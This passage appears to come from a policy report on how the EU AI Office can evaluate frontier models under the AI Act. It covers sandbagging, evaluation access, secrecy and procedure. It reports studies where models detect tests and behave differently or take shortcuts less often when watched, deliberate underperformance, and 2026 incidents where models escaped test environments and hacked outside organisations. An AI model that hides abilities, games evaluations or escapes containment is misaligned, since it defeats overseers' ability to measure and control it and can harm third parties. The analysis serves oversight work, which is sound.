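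| Whistleblowers | An intention to lower the score, even if the results look normal | Anything that employees don't know about or don't report |
| Regulator's result takes precedence | Careless or deliberately poor testing by the provider | A model that underperforms for the regulator too |

The study's wording limits the last remedy to cases where the regulator gets a substantially better result using "the same methods" that the provider claimed to use. A provider that openly used a weak method would have claimed nothing false, so a better result from a stronger method wouldn't automatically replace its own. It would be safer to let the regulator rely on any higher score that it can reproduce, once it has ruled out leaked questions and faulty scoring. Solving a hard new problem shows that a model has the ability, while failing may only mean that the test didn't bring it out.

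Agent tests remain the weakest point, as Hobbhahn and colleagues partly concede. They have many more settings to choose, and it is hard to prove that a poor choice was deliberate, since only a whistleblower is likely to supply direct evidence of intent.

### Models that recognise a test

Current models can often tell that they are being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have gone from having almost none of this ability to nearly matching American models within months.

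These measurements also depend on test conditions. About 11% of the variation in the answers came from which model had written the real-use records, and every model that judged the records rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use. Li and colleagues correct for this because it can change the ranking.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour change as separate questions and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one the evaluators measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

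In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six models respected warnings while working as agents in a test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, although most people would have expected them to do better. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

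The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions to tell a model only that it was being tested, which made no significant difference. Naming the right purpose raised its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The guesses therefore probably affected the success rate, rather than just correlating with it. However, the study covers only six models from one company, and its test cases only approximately match real ones.

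*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that a model's compliance with a request is linked to whether it interprets the prompt as a test of capability or of safety. This could directly affect classification, since a model may refuse to answer a difficult biology question if it interprets the question as a safety test.

Other evidence suggests that test conditions can make a model look safer than it is. In one test environment, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If a safety rule flagged models that took shortcuts in more than 20% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on one sentence in the prompt. These results come from a single environment, chosen because the effect was likely to show there, so the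 size of the change may not be typical.

Developers' published figures on test recognition are hard to use. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% alone doesn't show in which direction to correct the safety result.

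A safety test can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use, even though the scores did not accurately show how well they would do. A regulator could therefore put some trust in a finding that one model respects warnings more often than another, but much less in a finding that it does so 90% of the time. If a decision depends on the actual rate, evaluators would need to compare the test results with records of real use, or at least report results separately for runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test.

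*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. An evaluator working for the Commission may have to do the same. The Commission would then have to judge the provider's compliance on other evidence, such as incident reports and the provider's own monitoring.

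## Access to the model and the steps of an official evaluation

An evaluator who can retrain a model, or read its internal activity while it answers, has a better chance of finding out whether it behaves differently because it has detected a test. Asking it more questions seldom reveals this. Developers normally decide how much access outside testers get. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access, but only through a legal procedure that usually starts with a request for documents.

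No official evaluation is public yet, so this section uses a hypothetical example to illustrate the steps. A company sells a systemic-risk model and reports that it solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Several members of the scientific panel suspect that the model can do far better.

### From a warning to a decision to test

Article 90(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, allows the panel to alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The hacking case falls under the first of these grounds. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel, 31 of the 60 members would have to vote for the alert.

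Members who want more evidence first can try to get documents from the provider. A third of the panel must authorise the rapporteur to ask for them, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read any documents the provider supplies, so the other 57 members would have to vote without seeing what may be the best evidence.

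The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert, from the day it has all the information it asked for. It can request information, start an evaluation, ask for corrective measures or close the alert, and the panel can't force it to test anything.

The AI Office can act without an alert. It has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Whatever prompts it to act, its usual next step is to request information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading reply. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main duties. Suppose the company sends its 20% score with few details of the prompts and tools it used.

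The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds:

- It can check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It can investigate EU-level risks from a systemic-risk model, in particular after an alert about a concrete risk.

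The second ground doesn't require the AI Office to ask for documents first. In neither case does the Board have to agree.

There seems to be a gap for models outside the systemic-risk class. If the panel warns that such a model belongs in that class, the second ground doesn't clearly apply, because it covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Office would probably have to treat the evaluation as a check on whether the provider complied with any duty to notify the Commission, and request documents first. A provider could dispute that reading. The gap is awkward because the JRC studies mostly propose methods for this kind of case.

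Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can also appoint independent experts at this stage. The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies what the provider must make accessible and by when.

### What each level of access reveals

The details are in the European Commission's 2026 regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lists six kinds of access but doesn't explain what each is for. They overlap, and an evaluation may need several:

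| Access | What an evaluator could find out | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | How the model answers, and how often it succeeds or refuses | Whether a failure comes from the model, a filter or training to fail |
| Internal access | How unreleased versions and versions without safeguards behave | Why they behave that way |
| Source code | How the provider trained and filtered the model, and whether its software treats testers differently | What the trained model can do |
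| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Whether brief retraining brings out hidden abilities | How well the filters and monitoring around the model work |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether outsiders could steal the model, or an agent could leave its test environment | Whether the model would try to leave |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Whether the model acts differently after the evaluator edits its memory or internal activity | How often the altered situation would arise in real use |

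The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and for other kinds of access too. The main limit is that the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a demand for the model's weights would be hard to justify if the experts only wanted to compare exam scores, because an API is enough for that.

In the invented case, the experts first test the model through the API, and it scores 22%, close to the company's figure. A version without safeguards scores 25%, so refusals explain little of the low score. The experts then use the weights to fine-tune the model on a few hundred solved exercises that don't overlap with the test, and its score rises to 60%.

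The rise could mean that the model already had the skill, or that it learned the skill from the exercises. To find out, the experts train a comparable model on the same exercises, and its score rises only from 22% to 27%. This makes a hidden ability much more likely, but it doesn't show whether the company hid the ability on purpose, the model underperformed without being instructed to, or the original test was poor. To determine this, the experts would need the training code and records of earlier tests.

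A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this, researchers can look for patterns of internal activity that appear when the model recognises a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. An outside tester with only API access couldn't have run that experiment. It provides better evidence than asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested, but it isn't conclusive, because suppressing one pattern may disturb others.

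The access decision can also set minimum speeds, which can determine whether a test is feasible. Suppose a test has 500 hacking tasks and the model writes 200,000 tokens on each. At 50 tokens a second, the test takes 23 days if the tasks run one at a time, and a little over a day if 20 run at once. A provider could otherwise make a serious evaluation impossible by offering full access through a very slow connection. The regulation therefore prohibits technical or other constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

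The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the Commission's secret questions and train its next model on them, or learn to recognise the testers' accounts. But logs also help a provider notice when an agent starts doing something dangerous, so if they are off during a hacking test, the experts need good logs of their own.

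The list covers technology and documents but doesn't mention interviews with the provider's staff, who may know why a test went badly or which results were left out of a report. Mondaq describes a power to interview people during inspections, but that power applies to certain AI systems rather than models. The structured dialogue may partly make up for the lack of interviews, though the provider can choose whom it sends.

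### What testers get by agreement

Outside testers normally get less access, and only with the developer's consent. METR, which measures the time horizons of AI agents, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolding. It expected more effort to bring out better performance. When METR tested GPT-5 that August, it could also read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR had to take those answers largely on trust, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

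The British and American government institutes have had deeper access to some systems. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation versions of its systems with and without safeguards, along with internal documentation. OpenAI gave the British institute models that don't refuse harmful requests and non-public details of its safeguards. This corresponds roughly to internal access in the table. Neither company mentioned handing over weights in its account.

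Access by agreement can come before a model's release, and a developer's engineers have good reason to help make it work, but a tester can't insist on it. The Commission had this problem in spring 2026, when it wanted to examine models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the regulator depended on such offers. Access to Anthropic's Mythos was more contentious. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed" once its powers began in August, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports.

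More time with the same access doesn't always help. In 2026, an evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Another month of conversations with the model might have helped little. Studying its internal activity would have been more promising, though it might not have settled the matter.

The AI Office is now exploring "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on this for January 2027. Embedded evaluators could talk to staff and follow a model through development, which isn't possible in a single official test. But after months inside a company, they may come to see things as its staff do. The workshop may therefore discuss rotating evaluators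 and imposing cooling-off periods.

### Secrecy and security

Someone with access to a frontier model's weights could leak a product worth billions. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check that the expert has, or can use, adequate security protocols. The expert must maintain these protocols throughout the appointment and has the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, which continues after they leave. Under Article 78 of the Act, experts should also collect only the data they strictly need and delete it afterwards.

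These duties protect information, but a test can go wrong in other ways. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a configuration error at Irregular, an outside company testing for Anthropic, had given the model real internet access. An expert working for the Commission could make the same mistake. The regulation doesn't specifically mention keeping a model contained during a test, so the Commission would be wise to require it in the expert's contract and in the access decision.

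Leaving the weights on the provider's computers and letting the experts work there would usually be safest. This lowers the risk of theft, and the Commission doesn't have to buy hardware. But it also makes the tests harder to keep secret from the provider, even if logging is turned off.

### From findings to measures

The regulation covers access at length but doesn't specify how long testing should last or what form the experts' findings should take. The experts in the hacking case might report scores with margins of error, the settings they used and their explanation for the jump to 60%. The Commission then has to decide the legal consequences.

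Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a systemic risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Documents alone aren't enough for that request, so the experts' work carries considerable weight. The provider can instead offer commitments, such as stronger safeguards against requests for help with hacking, and the Commission can make them binding.

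The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. For this, there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence of an infringement. The second condition could be a problem, because the interim power wouldn't seem to apply to a dangerous model whose provider followed every rule.

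The Commission can open separate proceedings for a fine before, after or without an evaluation. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, ignored a request for measures or refused access to its model. The company in the example might face a fine for a misleading reply even if it agreed to fix the model. But a low score from poor testing doesn't prove negligence, and the company would probably argue that its evaluators had honestly done their best.

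The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Each request for information or access restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The limit is extended while a case is in court. The Commission can close proceedings and later reopen them, for example if the provider breaks a binding commitment or the systemic risk changes significantly.

### The right to reply

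Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft regulation had allowed at least 14 days, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The reply may be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. A provider can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline.

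Three weeks is a short time to dispute a complicated test. The company in the example would want to repeat the fine-tuning, try other exercises and check whether the comparison model was a fair choice. It could prepare some of this earlier if the experts shared interim results, but the regulation doesn't give it a right to comment on their report before the preliminary findings arrive. Letting it comment on factual errors before then would take little effort and could catch mistakes like the token-limit error in the JRC study's trial of the capability index.

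The provider can see the Commission's file only after the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. The provider also names a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can normally see the rest of the file without redactions. They may not be employees of the provider or share confidential documents with it.

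This could leave the provider's advisers unable to ask its engineers about a flaw they notice in a rival's test results or the Commission's secret hacking tasks. The right of access to the file also excludes internal documents of the Commission and the panel, and it isn't clear whether an appointed expert's working notes count as internal. If the Commission relies on the 60% score, a court would probably expect the provider's side to see enough to challenge it.

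### Trade secrets and publication

The 2026 regulation does not require publication of an evaluation, its results or the decision that granted access. It prohibits the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained in proceedings, apart from the access to the file described above and exceptions in the Act. The rules on the panel are more open, but they still let the Commission withhold an opinion to protect trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

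Providers have good reasons to want secrecy. A detailed report might reveal how a provider trains its models, and a list of successful attacks could help criminals before the provider has fixed the weaknesses. The Commission also benefits from secrecy, because published test questions soon stop being useful.

But if the results are kept private, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, and companies that build on the model would not know why the Commission had left it on the market. Publication would also put some pressure on the Commission, which would have to explain itself if it repeatedly found serious problems and did nothing.

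Most of the conflict seems manageable. The Commission could publish the question it asked, the access it got, the type and number of tests, and the main results with their margins of error, while keeping the tasks, attack methods and technical details of the model secret. The AI Office's workshop also raises the question of whether reports should indicate what was redacted and whether it affects the conclusions. This is important because readers can learn very little from a finding of "no serious concern" if the redacted pages include tests the model failed.

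The workshop will also consider whether embedded evaluators may publish what access they were refused, and how long a provider may delay a report. METR's experience with GPT-5 suggests that these terms matter. A company that must approve a report can influence it without asking for changes, because the evaluator knows the company will read the draft.

### The record since August 2026

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public record of an alert from the panel, a decision demanding access to a model, or an official evaluation under Article 92. The European Commission's page on the panel lists no alerts. The panel could have sent one in confidence, since the list of documents its secretariat must publish doesn't expressly include alerts.

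The AI Office has asked companies for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. That fits Mätzler's date of 24 August for the first requests and rules out Mondaq's date of 29 August.

A second round, in October, concerned the summer's hacking incidents. These included the three break-ins by Claude and an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient.

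The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed questions to these requests. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to KultureGeek, the companies replied on 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so officially it had not yet gone beyond this stage with either company.

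The procedure tends to begin with documents, so four months without an evaluation isn't surprising. Limited capacity may also be a reason. Pisonero Hernández puts the AI Office's safety staff at 40 out of 140, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and qualified independent evaluators as even scarcer.

The main question about these incidents is whether the companies assessed the risk properly before the summer, so testing the models might not be the best way to investigate. Tests could show whether the models still try to break out, but old risk assessments, emails and configuration files would be more useful for answering the main question. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help establish whether the companies have fixed the weaknesses.

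The Commission may also face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers incidents that happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think such incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the Commission loses that argument, it could still evaluate versions already on the market, because an investigation of systemic risk under Article 92 doesn't require a breach of the rules.
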